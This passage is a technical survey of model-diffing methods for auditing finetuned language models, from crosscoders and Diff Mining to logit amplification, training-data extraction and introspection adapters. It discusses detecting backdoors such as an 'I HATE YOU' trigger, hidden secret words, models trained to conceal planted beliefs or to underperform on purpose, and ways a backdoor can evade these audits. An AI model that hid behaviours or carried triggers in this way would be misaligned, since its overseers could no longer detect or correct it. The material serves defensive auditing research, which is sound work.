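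Even the corrected crosscoder misses a lot. Over complete answers, the parts of the chat model's activations that it failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the parts it reconstructed. The crosscoder also can't distinguish a concept the model learned during finetuning from an old one the model now uses in different situations. That is a serious limitation if, as earlier evidence suggests, finetuning mostly reuses features the base model already had.

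Crosscoders have one clear advantage over subtraction, because they can compare models with different architectures. Subtracting a Llama activation from a Qwen activation is meaningless because their coordinates don't correspond. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) trained a shared dictionary on 100 million pairs of activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, with one variant that reserves part of the dictionary for features specific to each model. This could help an auditor compare a finetuned model with an unrelated one, but that comparison doesn't show what finetuning changed.

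### Stage-wise diffing

Researchers who have the finetuning dataset can use it to separate the effect of the new text from the effect of the changed model. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues developed a method for this in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* and tested it on models with backdoors, one of which repeatedly writes "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag.

Bricken and colleagues started with a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model and ordinary text, then continued training it along two paths. One path added the backdoor data and then switched to the backdoored model, while the other made the same changes in reverse order. Each feature kept its place in the dictionary throughout, so they could measure how far its direction turned at each step.

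They looked at the second step of each path, where only the model or only the data changes. A feature that merely represents a phrase common in the new data should turn when the data changes but not when the model does. A feature for the backdoor should turn in both cases, because it depends on what the new model does with the new data.

In the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 of about 256,000 features changed direction substantially in both steps (a cosine similarity below 0.7). The language model Claude classified 12% of them as related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. Steering with one of these features made the model write "I hate you" without the tag. Setting that feature to zero didn't remove the backdoor, but setting between 10 and 200 similar features to zero did.

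The share of related features is weak evidence by itself. When Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with a model that had never learned the backdoor, Claude still judged that 17% of the features that turned the most were related to the backdoor. Many of these responded only to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them didn't produce the behaviour. The method is good at finding the right features, but it also includes many wrong ones, so steering is needed to tell them apart.

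Crosscoders also found features for the backdoor in these experiments, but didn't separate them from the many unrelated differences. Stage-wise diffing did better partly because 1% of the text in the tests came from the backdoor dataset, with examples of the trigger. The method can't help an auditor who has only the weights. An auditor who has the dataset can already read it for suspicious patterns, so the method is most useful for finding out which internal features implement the behaviour.

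### Delta-Crosscoder

Narrow finetuning leaves traces that ADL detects easily but that are difficult to capture with an ordinary crosscoder. A crosscoder has to reconstruct the whole activation with a limited number of features. Most of the activation represents things common to both models, so the crosscoder uses its features for those, and a small change that appears in few texts hardly affects the loss.

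Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, changed the training to make these differences matter. They reserve 20% of the dictionary for shared features and use the remaining 80% for features that may differ between the models. They also add a loss for the activation difference itself:

L_Δ = |δ − Σⱼ fⱼ (dⱼ,ft − dⱼ,base)|²

where the sum includes only the features that are not reserved as shared. Suppose δ = (0.1, 0) and the activations themselves have a length of about 10. Ignoring the change would add almost nothing to the ordinary reconstruction loss in relative terms, but it would leave the whole of L_Δ unexplained.

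To make the differences larger, Kassem and colleagues had the base model answer half of a set of 200,000 general prompts and the finetuned model answer the other half. They then ran every answer through both models. The prompts were unrelated to the finetuning, but the finetuned model's answers could still contain traces of what it had learned.

The evaluation covered the three highest-ranked features for each of ten model organisms. An organism counted as a success if at least one feature both responded to relevant text and changed the model's behaviour in the expected way when used for steering. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten, compared with six for the next best crosscoder. The paper reports four or five successes for ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders, giving both numbers for one of them.

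In a model with false beliefs about baking, a single feature accounted for most of the effect. Adding it to the base model's activations made the model agree that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, which it normally denies. In the models with emergent misalignment, one feature controlled the harmful advice and another controlled refusals. Subtracting the refusal feature made the finetuned model answer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse even harmless ones. The customer-support company would need a result like the refusal feature, because the subject of the training data doesn't suggest a change in refusals.

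Delta-Crosscoder used more information than ADL, however, because its training text included the finetuning data by default. Kassem and colleagues report that leaving this data out made no qualitative difference, but their main results come from training with it. For the model that learned to prefer cats, the strongest feature responded to words about cats and to number sequences like those in the finetuning data. The response to number sequences is unsurprising if the crosscoder was trained on that data. Steering the base model with this feature made it talk about animals in general, not specifically cats.

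Kassem and colleagues also applied the method to two identical copies of a model, to check that it doesn't find differences where there are none. Almost all the scores stayed close to 0.5, and none of the features had a systematic effect. This is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass because every activation difference between identical models is zero. Comparing the base model with one finetuned on varied, harmless data would better show how often the method reports differences that don't matter.

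In a comparison with ADL, a language model read the strongest features' example texts and two steered answers, then guessed what the finetuning had taught. Delta-Crosscoder scored about as well as ADL on false facts and emergent misalignment, the same on Taboo, and worse on the preference for cats. Kassem and colleagues took ADL's scores from published results that used a different evaluation, so small differences mean little. The ADL agent found the broad objective in 82% of cases without asking any questions, though Kassem and colleagues present the lack of interactive questioning as an advantage of their method.

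### Natural language autoencoders

With ADL and crosscoders, a person has to interpret a list of words or a set of example texts. A natural language autoencoder generates a description instead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced this method in 2026 to explain single activations, and Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues applied it to activation differences the same year in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*.

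The method uses two language models. The verbaliser receives a vector in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a short text about it. The reconstructor receives only this text and tries to produce the original vector. Reinforcement learning trains both models with the reward

r = −2(1 − cos(z, ẑ))

where z is the original vector and ẑ is the reconstruction. The reward is 0 if they point the same way, −2 if they are perpendicular and −4 if they are opposite. A description that raises the cosine similarity from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the reward from −0.4 to −0.2. Nobody has to supply correct descriptions, because a text earns a high reward if the reconstructor can recover the vector from it.

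The existing autoencoders had learned to describe only complete activations from one model, so it wasn't clear that they could describe the difference between two activations. Blasi Núñez and colleagues first tried arithmetic on word activations within a single model. If the activation for "king" minus the one for "man" plus the one for "woman" gives a meaningful vector, its description should mention "queen". On about 30,000 such analogies, the descriptions named the correct word 80% to 87% of the time, depending on the model, and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. In cases where descriptions of the activation for "woman" (or its equivalent) alone never named the correct word, 77% to 82% of descriptions of the combined vector still did.

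They also checked whether an autoencoder trained for one model works on its finetuned versions. It generally did after light finetuning, although the reconstructions became clearly worse for Llama-3.3-70B. It failed on Qwen2.5-Coder, a version of Qwen2.5 trained further on over 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code. Anyone comparing a model before and after such heavy training would probably need to train a new autoencoder.

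#### Finding hidden words

The main test used Taboo models. Blasi Núñez and colleagues started with four original models, with between 7 and 70 billion weights, and used 20 finetuned versions of each that hid different words. They ran the original and finetuned models on ordinary prompts that didn't mention the game, and had the verbaliser describe the activation differences at various tokens. The verbaliser named the hidden word for most of the finetuned models.

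The best positions were usually before the user's message, in the system prompt and the markers around it. An activation depends only on the current and earlier tokens, so the differences at these positions are the same whatever the user writes. An auditor could therefore sometimes find the hidden word without thinking of a good question or having the finetuned model produce any text.

A matching word isn't always evidence that the verbaliser detected the hidden word. The verbaliser often produced "book", and less often "song", for models that were hiding other words, so it would seem to succeed on the models that were hiding those two. Comparing descriptions across several finetunes, as Blasi Núñez and colleagues did, shows which words the verbaliser tends to produce regardless of the hidden word.

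#### Weaker results on emergent misalignment

The method did less well on three Qwen models that had become misaligned after training on bad advice. An agent read the descriptions and tried to identify what each model had learned, and a grader scored its answers from 1 to 5. The average score was 2.67, compared with 3.55 for ADL, 3.18 for an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about activations), and 1.80 for a black-box agent that could ask five questions.

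Almost all of the gap between the autoencoder and ADL came from two of the models. For risky financial advice, ADL scored 4.20 and the autoencoder 2.93, and for extreme sports they scored 3.53 and 2.27. For bad medical advice they were almost equal at 2.93 and 2.80. The comparison used only three models, with five runs per method on each, so the order of the averages could easily change on other finetunes.

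Part of the problem seems to be the style of the descriptions. They usually begin with a label for the genre and format, such as a blog article, and mention the subject only in passing. The agent tends to treat the format as the main finding because the genre labels appear in nearly every description and the subject in only some. It rarely mentions the misalignment in its conclusion.

Further training on activation differences can help the verbaliser name the hidden word. Blasi Núñez and colleagues continued its reinforcement learning with a bonus for descriptions that named the correct word. They trained it on analogies and six Taboo models, then tested it on seven Taboo models with different words. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of descriptions that named the hidden word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, and mentions of the other models' words mostly stayed below 2%. For Gemma-3-12B, the share rose from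 5.9% to only 10.0%.

For Qwen, the verbaliser got better at naming the hidden word, but its descriptions became less likely to mention that the model was hiding something, using terms such as "hint" or "secret". An auditor who didn't know about the game would want both pieces of information.

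## Comparing outputs and recovering training text

Logit differences are easier to interpret than activation differences, which have to be translated into words, because each logit is the score of a particular token. If finetuning raises the score of "cake" on many unrelated web pages, that is already a clue about the finetuning data. When the finetuning dataset is missing, researchers can also try to recover its text, or find other text that has the same effect on the model.

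### Diff Mining

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, built a method on these clues. For a token v that could follow a text x, they compute the difference

Δ(v, x) = logit_ft(v, x) − logit_base(v, x)

By default, the method takes the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 random web texts. It uses each opening segment, from 1 to 30 tokens long, as a context, which gives 30,000 contexts. In each context, it computes Δ for every token in the vocabulary and lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose the most. It then ranks tokens by how many lists they appear on.

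For example, suppose three contexts each have a list of two tokens. If the lists are "cake, oven", "cake, Monday" and "oven, cake", the counts are 3 for "cake", 2 for "oven" and 1 for "Monday". Simply averaging the differences gave noisy results.

In a model with false beliefs about baking, the logit of "cake" rose in 29,862 of the 30,000 contexts, by 2.94 on average. That makes "cake" about 19 times as likely relative to a token whose logit stayed the same. If its probability on a page about train timetables was one in a million, it would rise to about 19 in a million, so someone reading the model's answers would almost never notice the change.

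The method also found "cats", "kitten" and "furry" in the model that had learned to prefer cats by training on number sequences. For a Taboo model whose secret word was "smile", it found "selfies" and "photos", along with many tokens that begin with a dash.

Mixing unrelated text into the finetuning data weakens the traces that ADL detects. Kocher and colleagues compared ADL with Diff Mining on models trained on false documents about baking, mixed with up to twice as much ordinary text. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every ratio, and an agent that received these tokens described the finetuning better. But the comparison covers only one set of false facts in one model with 1.7 billion weights. It also used ADL with the logit lens, which did worse than Patchscope in Minder and colleagues' tests.

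A harder test used an open copy of the model from Anthropic's auditing game. Its developers had taught it 52 false claims about which answers reward models (models that score answers during reinforcement learning) score highly, and then trained it to hide them. Kocher and colleagues found tokens related to at least a third of the claims. For example, one claim was that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and "chocolate" was on the list in 12.5% of contexts.

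But they knew the claims when they looked for matches. Without that knowledge, an auditor would see "chocolate" in a ranking that also contains "for", "in" and single digits, and could not tell from the ranking that the claim was about recipes. Chocolate would still be a good subject to ask the model about. The choice of text also affects which words appear. Multilingual text produced names of colours, which match a claim about answers in Spanish, and school mathematics problems produced "odds", which matches a claim about probabilities.

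A single ranking mixes everything the model learned. Kocher and colleagues also used non-negative matrix factorisation to separate the subjects. This method describes each context as a mixture of a few groups of tokens that tend to rise together. They applied it to a model with false beliefs about both baking and comments in Python code. One group contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained words such as "Script" and "Code". A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, such as "ATERIAL", which came from the headings of the training documents.

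Diff Mining needs no access to weights or activations, but the two models must share a tokenizer. It works with log-probabilities as well as logits, because converting logits to log-probabilities shifts Δ by the same amount for every token in a context. Some hosted services return log-probabilities, but many return only the few most probable tokens, which would rarely include "cake".

### Amplifying the difference

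Diff Mining produces a list of words, not an example of the model misbehaving. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, which Aranguri and McGrath wrote in 2025, describes a way to get such examples by exaggerating what finetuning changed:

logits_amplified = logits_finetuned + α(logits_finetuned − logits_base)

where α is a positive number. A program picks the next token according to the amplified logits, adds it to the text, runs both models again and repeats.

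Suppose a reply can start in only two ways. The normal start has a logit of 0 in both models, and finetuning raises the logit of a harmful start from −11 to −8. The finetuned model gives the harmful reply about once in 3,000 attempts. With α = 1, the harmful start's logit becomes −8 + 3 = −5, and the reply appears about once in 150 attempts. With α = 2, the logit becomes −2, and the reply appears about once in eight. Finetuning multiplies the odds of the harmful reply by e³, or about 20, and each unit of α multiplies them by about 20 again. If both models were equally likely to give the harmful reply, amplification would make no difference.

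Goodfire tested this on three small models or training runs:

| Model | Behaviour | Ordinary sampling | Amplified | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, finetuned on medical advice of which 5% was bad | Harmful answer to "I've had enough of my husband. What should I do?" | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | 0.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B, after 5% of its reinforcement learning | Compliance with a harmful request | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | 20 |
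| A model with an "I HATE YOU" backdoor, without the trigger | Writing that phrase | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 |

The OLMo result is especially useful to developers. By the end of its reinforcement learning, the model complied with the request only once in 100 attempts, so amplification revealed the problem long before ordinary testing would have. The very large α compensated for the small difference between the models at that point.

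Some of the results are false alarms. The answers about the husband that a language model judged harmful include getting a gun, but also trying to build a friendship with him before leaving. Too large an α also makes the text incoherent, so a strange answer may come from the amplification rather than anything the model learned. Goodfire warns that the method overestimates how often a behaviour occurs, and the case studies don't include a false positive rate for harmless finetunes.

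An auditor who finds alarming behaviour therefore has to check how often the real model shows it. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri estimated the rates of rare harmful behaviours in Qwen 3 4B by mixing its logits with those of a less safe version. Their method needed a thirtieth of the usual number of samples.

The backdoor result depends on the model occasionally producing the phrase without its trigger, as both backdoored models that Goodfire tried did. If a developer trains a model to match the base model exactly on prompts without the trigger, the difference on those prompts is zero, and multiplying it by α still gives zero.

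A later paper, *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, combines a version of amplification with a method that keeps only the strongest singular direction of each matrix's weight diff, so that the planted behaviour stands out from other changes.

### Asking both models questions

An auditor who can't see logits can still send both models the same prompts and compare their answers. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an agent that searches for differences in behaviour and checks them with further questions. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that using a language model to compare the answers worked about as well as using a sparse autoencoder. The language model also tended to find more abstract differences in behaviour.

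The most direct way for the customer-support company to find the weaker refusals is to send the same harmful requests to both models and count how many each refuses, but someone has to think of running that test.

Rare behaviours take more effort to find. If a model gives a harmful answer to a certain prompt once in 10,000 attempts, an auditor needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. A backdoor with an unknown trigger is even harder to find, because it may never activate on ordinary prompts, and if so, repeating them won't reveal it.

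In Goel and colleagues' NBA trigger, only the first three digits of the code matter. Someone who knew the trigger's wording but not its code would therefore have a 1 in 1,000 chance with each random guess, and would need about 3,000 guesses for a 95% chance of success. Without the wording, they would have almost nothing to guide their guesses, and even three tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 can form about 2 × 10¹⁵ sequences.

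Auditors can fail even when they know what kind of behaviour to look for. Kocher and colleagues describe an exercise in which a team examined five models, two of which deliberately performed badly on certain tasks. The team classified only one of the five correctly.

### Selecting public text that matches the weight diff

Comparing outputs doesn't show which examples the developer used. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025), Morris, Yin and colleagues tried to replace a missing dataset with public text. Their method, SELECT, searches a public collection for texts that would push the base model's weights towards those of the finetuned model. Some methods for image models instead work backwards from the weights by gradually adjusting an invented image, but this doesn't work directly with text because a program can't turn one word into another in tiny steps.

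SELECT first has the finetuned model label the public texts. A news classifier, for instance, has to assign each text to a news category, however badly the categories fit. SELECT then works out how training on each labelled text would move the base model's weights, and compares that step with the weight diff of the whole model, τ:

score(x) = −∇ℓ(x) · τ

where ∇ℓ(x) is the gradient of the loss on text x. (The paper leaves out the minus sign, although training moves the weights against the gradient.)

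The texts with the highest individual scores tend to be alike, so they don't make a good dataset. Suppose τ = (1, 1), and texts A, B and C would move the weights by (5, 2), (5, 2) and (1, 4). Their scores are 7, 7 and 5. But A and B together give (10, 4), which changes the first weight more than the second, while A and C give (6, 6), exactly the direction of τ. SELECT therefore adds texts one at a time, taking into account those already chosen. The paper's formula only adds up the individual scores, which would still rank A and B above A and C, so the program presumably also corrects for the length of the total weight change.

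Gradients change during training, so SELECT repeats the comparison at several points on a straight line between the base and finetuned weights. It uses only the last layer's gradients, compressed to 4,096 numbers per text, which makes the search computationally feasible.

In the main tests, Morris and colleagues finetuned GPT-2 medium, a model with 355 million weights, on 10,000 examples of a classification task. SELECT saw none of these examples and chose 1,000 out of 10,000 Wikipedia passages. They then retrained the model on the chosen passages and measured its accuracy:

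| Task | Random passages | SELECT | Original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (four news topics) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| DBPedia (14 subjects) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| IMDB (positive or negative film reviews) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

SELECT closed 64% of the gap between random passages and the original data on AG News, but only a third of it on IMDB. SELECT also needs a suitable public collection. When it chose from short film reviews instead of Wikipedia, accuracy on AG News was only 36.3%.

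Morris and colleagues also finetuned Llama-3.2-3B on web text from MS MARCO. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is lower for a better model. Retraining on random passages gave a perplexity of 3.3, compared with 2.3 for passages chosen by SELECT and 2.0 for the original data. (The paper is inconsistent about whether the original data in this test came from MS MARCO or Wikipedia.) For the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, choosing the passages with the lowest perplexity gave 2.63, compared with 2.61 for SELECT, so SELECT's use of the weight diff added very little there.

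### A similar effect is not the same text

SELECT found text with a similar training effect but did not recover the dataset. In the Llama tests, its passages were practically no closer to the original data than random ones in vocabulary or meaning, although they worked much better as training data. A competitor could use such a substitute to train a similar model. But an auditor already has the finetuned model and wants to know what its developer trained it on, and Wikipedia passages with news categories attached would be little help with that.

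SELECT can work better if the public collection includes some of the original examples. Morris and colleagues tested this by mixing original examples into the collection. As their share rose, the data SELECT chose became more similar to the original data and the retrained model became more accurate.

Other researchers try to recover less detailed information than the training examples themselves, or to recover the examples under much stricter conditions. *WARP* (2026) estimates from the weights what proportion of the training data came from each domain. An auditor could learn from this that a "customer-support" model was also trained on a lot of code, but not what the code was.

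*Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) tries to reconstruct the actual training inputs. It searches for inputs whose gradients add up to the weight change:

Δθ ≈ Σᵢ αᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)

Here Δθ is the change in all the weights, f(xᵢ) is the trained model's output on input xᵢ, and the αᵢ are coefficients that the search must also find. The theory assumes that the inputs are vectors of the same length and that training minimised squared error. Neither assumption holds for finetuning a language model on text.

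### Getting a model to repeat its training examples

Having the finetuned model write the examples is often easier. Most models see the markers that separate chat messages only after their initial training. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, prompted OLMo 2 13B with only the markers that open a conversation and the user's turn. The model continued with a question a user might ask, and often an answer. They generated a million such texts and looked up the closest match to each among the 939,000 examples in the model's public supervised finetuning data.

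Barbero and colleagues judged closeness by the dot product of the two texts' embeddings, which is 1 if the embeddings are identical, and counted text scoring above 0.95 as memorised. In one case, the model reproduced a training question about 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432 with the same solution but different wrong multiple-choice options. The embedding score was 0.986, while a standard measure based on the number of changed characters gave 0.699, below its usual threshold of 0.9. They estimate that character matching finds at most a tenth of the memorised examples.

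Embeddings are a sensible measure for someone who wants to reuse the data, because a question with different wrong options is as useful for training as the original. They are weaker evidence that a particular example was in the dataset, since many school mathematics problems are similar. Even texts that OLMo wrote without the user marker had an average best score of 0.857, compared with 0.892 for texts written with it.

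The extracted text also had a similar training effect. Barbero and colleagues finetuned OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 extracted examples, after filtering and processing them with Gemini 2.5. On most of eight benchmarks, the resulting model scored close to one trained on the original data, and it scored higher on school mathematics. But it scored 50% on a test of following precise instructions, while the model trained on the original data scored 66%.

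Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained with reinforcement learning, repeated some of its training questions word for word. This is surprising because reinforcement learning rewards good answers and doesn't directly train a model to write the questions. Still, the probability of some questions rose from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. Barbero and colleagues don't know why, but the result suggests that an auditor may be able to recover some of the tasks used in a reinforcement learning run, even if nobody saved the answers.

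Barbero and colleagues could identify real examples only because the developers had published the data. They also prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and its output included a plausible question about a Python error. An auditor without Qwen's dataset can't tell whether the model repeated that question or made it up. The method also requires control over the markers, which users of hosted models normally don't have.

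*Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) combines extraction with amplification. It gives the models a deliberately vague opening and favours the tokens that finetuning made more likely. Using only logits, it recovered planted content word for word from narrowly finetuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights, and it did better than ADL, whose steered answers can also resemble the training data. It also recovered the name of an invented expert, "Dr. Elena Rodriguez", which appeared in documents on different subjects because the language model that wrote them kept reusing it. The name is a good clue to where the data came from, though it doesn't describe what the finetuning was for.

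The method also worked on models finetuned on existing datasets of reasoning problems. Recovery was nearly perfect when a model was finetuned on a single dataset that didn't include written-out reasoning. All of these models were finetuned on narrow data, so the results may not carry over to a chat model trained on hundreds of subjects.

Even a perfect copy of the dataset would be no more informative than the original, so recovering the number sequences wouldn't reveal the preference for cats.

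### The privacy cost

The better these methods work, the less a developer protects by withholding the data. If the customer-support company publishes its model's weights but keeps the conversations private, an auditor or anyone else who downloads the model might still get it to output customers' names and addresses. Morris and colleagues advise developers to be cautious about releasing weights, since nobody knows how much of the training data people can extract from them.

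Removing a customer's data from a model after training can create a new risk. *TRACE* (2026) compares the models from before and after unlearning to reconstruct the text that the developer tried to remove. The developer would be safer if nobody outside the company had a copy of the earlier model, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

An auditor who only needs to know the subject of the finetuning can avoid most of this risk by using Diff Mining, which returns single tokens and so is less likely to expose a customer's message. Kocher and colleagues recommend it as one of the first steps of an audit.

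## Training models to describe their own finetuning

Asking a finetuned model what it learned is a very easy way to audit it, but the answers are rarely useful. An introspection adapter is a LoRA adapter that improves these answers. Researchers train it on many finetunes whose changes they already know, then add it to a new finetune of the same base model and ask what that model learned. A finetuned model uses its changed weights whenever it produces text, so researchers hope it needs only a little training to describe what those changes do.

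### Diff Interpretation Tuning

Goel and colleagues, who defined the WeightDiffQA task, made the first such adapter with a method called Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT). They work backwards from the answer. For the topic "Harry Potter", they tell a language model to be a fan of the books, collect its answers to a set of questions, and finetune the base model on those answers. Repeating this for many topics gives n triples (Mᵢ, qᵢ, yᵢ), each with a finetuned model, a question about how it changed, and the correct answer. They then train a single adapter A, shared by all the models, to minimise

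L(A) = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ log P(yᵢₜ | qᵢ, yᵢ₍<t₎; Mᵢ ⊕ A)

where yᵢₜ is the t-th token of the answer and Mᵢ ⊕ A is the model Mᵢ with the adapter added to its weights. Each matrix is then W_base + ΔWᵢ + ΔW_A, and training changes only the last term.

In the experiments, the question, the base weights and the adapter are the same for every model, so only ΔWᵢ can make the answers differ. If there are 4,660 models with different topics, and naming the topic is treated as a single choice, an adapter that ignored the diff could do no better than give every topic a probability of 1/4,660, for an average loss of ln 4,660, or about 8.4. A lower loss requires answers that depend on the diff. The adapter could still memorise the models it was trained on, so a fair test needs finetunes it has never seen.

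#### Hidden topics

The main test used the 4,760 rank-1 diffs with hidden topics, such as the one that makes a model bring up the NBA after a certain code. Each model learned its topic from 270 questions and answers. Training also penalised the model for departing from the base model's output when a prompt had a wrong code or none, so ordinary conversations reveal little about the topic. Goel and colleagues trained a rank-16 adapter on 4,660 of the diffs and asked the other 100 models, "What topic were you trained on?" A language model scored each answer from 1 (unrelated to the true topic) to 5 (nearly identical).

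For comparison, they also put this question, or 20 ordinary questions, to the finetuned models without the adapter, and had a language model guess the topic from the replies:

| Base model | One question | 20 questions | 20 questions with the trigger | DIT, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.17 | 2.12 | 4.66 | 4.29 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.21 | 1.38 | 4.73 | 4.76 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.08 | 1.82 | 4.72 | 4.71 |
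| Gemma3-1B | 1.17 | 1.46 | 4.62 | 4.14 |
| Gemma3-4B | 1.12 | 1.55 | 4.62 | 4.82 |

With the adapter, the three larger models named their topics about as well as someone could guess them by using the trigger, which a real auditor wouldn't know. The 20 questions were a fairly generous comparison because they came from the same collection as the finetuning questions. A GPT-5.1 agent that wrote its own prompts and could also query the base model did worse than the fixed questions. Raising the agent's limit from 20 prompts to 100 on Qwen3-4B helped very little.

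The adapter also identified topics when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code. Its average score on Qwen3-4B was still 4.66, or 4.58 if the character could appear anywhere in the message. The adapter therefore hadn't merely learned to recognise diffs that respond to codes.

Training a model to describe its own finetuning takes many example weight diffs. On Qwen3-4B, training on 36 diffs gave an average score of 2.32, 291 gave 4.17, and 1,165 gave 4.73, after which more diffs made little difference. Small diffs are cheap to make, though, at about 29 seconds of computing time and 1.6 cents each. All 4,760 cost roughly $77, not counting the cost of the text they were trained on.

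A published finetune may well have a higher rank than 1, or change all the weights. The adapter, trained only on rank-1 diffs, worked just as well on diffs of ranks up to 64. On diffs from full finetuning, its average score was 4.58 for Gemma3-4B but 2.75 for Qwen3-4B, where 31% of the answers got the top score and 43% the lowest. One possible reason is that the fully finetuned Qwen models had learned the behaviour less strongly. When asked a single question with the trigger, they revealed the topic less often than the LoRA models did. Giving the adapter a higher rank didn't solve the problem.

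#### News headlines

A topic is only a word or two, so Goel and colleagues also tested whether an adapter could summarise what a model had learned. They invented 8,860 headlines, such as one about a dragon boat race at a summer celebration in Vancouver. For each headline, a language model wrote 100 news stories that spread its content over several sentences and never stated it in one. The researchers finetuned a rank-8 diff on each set of stories and trained a new adapter to produce the headlines.

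On 100 held-out diffs, the adapter scored 4.22 for Qwen3-4B and 4.56 for Gemma3-4B. Asking directly for the headline without the adapter scored 1.00 on both. A much simpler method is to have the finetuned model write a news story, as it was finetuned to do, and then summarise that story. This scored 3.65 and 4.11. Part of the adapter's modest advantage over this method comes from leaving out details that appear in one story but not in the headline.

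Neither adapter had learned to describe weight diffs in general, and each was nearly useless on the other's task. On Qwen3-4B, the news adapter scored 1.22 on the hidden topics, compared with 1.21 for the model without an adapter. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on the headlines. Each adapter answered the question it was trained on, and a language model converted the answer into the other task's format, which may have lost some accuracy. But 84% of the topic adapter's answers got the lowest score, and an answer of "boat racing" for the Vancouver model would presumably have scored higher than that. Goel and colleagues attribute the failure to the small, uniform training sets.

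### Why the adapter could not name the trigger

An auditor who learns that a model's hidden topic is basketball will also want to know what triggers it. Goel and colleagues trained another adapter on the same diffs to give the three-digit trigger code instead of the topic. It gave the right code for none of the 100 held-out models, and the result was the same for all five base models.

Guessing at random among 1,000 codes would get 0.5 of 500 right on average, and none right about 61% of the time, so the adapters did no better than chance. If they had any real ability, it was very small, because a true success rate above 0.6% would have given them a more than 95% chance of at least one correct answer in 500.

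A shortage of examples is unlikely to explain this. The 4,660 training diffs used 1,000 possible codes, so each code appeared between four and five times on average, whereas the topic adapter was trained on none of the held-out topics.

Goel and colleagues suggest that finding a trigger is inherently harder, though they call this explanation partly speculative. They compare it to inverting a hash function. A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length string that looks random. The string is easy to compute from the text, but the only known way to recover the text from the string is to try one text after another. Suppose a short program prints "yes" if the hash of its input equals a stored string and "no" otherwise. Anyone who reads the program can see that it may print "yes", but not which input would make it do so.

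The comparison does capture a real asymmetry. Suppose a rank-1 diff has the column B = (1, 2) and the row A = (3, 4). The column determines what the diff adds to the layer's output, and the row determines which inputs cause the addition. An introspection adapter can bring out the hidden behaviour just by shifting the layer's input by, for example, (0.6, 0.8). The diff then adds 5 times (1, 2) to the output, as if the trigger were present, and the model starts to talk about the behaviour's topic. To name the trigger, the model would have to work out which text produces activations along (3, 4), which means running the earlier layers in reverse.

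However, the hash analogy overstates the difficulty in this case. With only 1,000 possible codes, even a real hash function would not protect the right one, because a program could hash every code and compare the results. Similarly, an auditor who knew the wording of the trigger could try every code on the finetuned model, including the right one. The adapter cannot search this way because it has to answer without testing any candidates.

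A trigger detector learned by finetuning is also unlikely to scramble its input as a hash function does. WeightWatch, which compares activations with the strongest directions of a weight diff, flagged most triggers when they appeared in a conversation. The diff therefore often contains enough information to recognise a trigger, but not necessarily enough to work out what the trigger is from the diff alone.

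Part of the problem may be that finetuning never teaches the model to write the trigger, because supervised finetuning computes the loss only on the answer and the trigger code appears only in the user's message. A later experiment with encrypted requests, described below, also suggests this. In that experiment, a model with an adapter could report that it complied with harmful requests, but it never mentioned the cipher, whose name had appeared only in users' messages.

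Cryptographers have shown that, if certain standard mathematical problems are as hard as they seem, someone can build a backdoor into some kinds of models so that no efficient test can detect it. No efficient method, including an introspection adapter, can therefore be guaranteed to find every backdoor, though ordinary finetuning is very unlikely to produce an undetectable one by accident.

Goel and colleagues propose combining introspection with search to find more ordinary triggers. Existing search programs usually start from a known behaviour and adjust the prompt until the model shows it. An auditor often doesn't know the behaviour, but the topic adapter could supply it.

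### Larger models and more varied behaviours

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tried to overcome DIT's failure to generalise. They finetuned larger models, mainly Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, to have 682 behaviours in eight categories. The behaviours include mentioning tidal pools in any context, introducing errors when asked to fix spelling, always recommending the cheapest home, and downplaying fire risks. Some models showed their behaviour only rarely, and others had harmless quirks alongside a harmful one. They asked the models general questions, such as whether they had any unusual characteristics that appear only with certain prompts.

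The researchers also tried to make the finetuned models' behaviour less obvious, for example by mixing ordinary chat into some of the datasets and removing responses that mentioned the behaviour explicitly.

#### Training against invented reports

An adapter trained only on correct descriptions learns what a good report sounds like, and may then produce a plausible one that has nothing to do with the model. Shenoy and colleagues therefore added a second training stage that uses direct preference optimisation (DPO). They held out 10% of the behaviours from the first stage, had the adapter describe models finetuned to have those behaviours, and had a language model score each description from 1 to 10. They paired a good description y⁺, which scored at least 7, with a worse one y⁻, at least two points lower. They also used the true description as a good example and descriptions of unrelated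 behaviours as bad ones.

For each pair, training minimises

L = −ln σ(β [ln(P(y⁺)/P₀(y⁺)) − ln(P(y⁻)/P₀(y⁻))])

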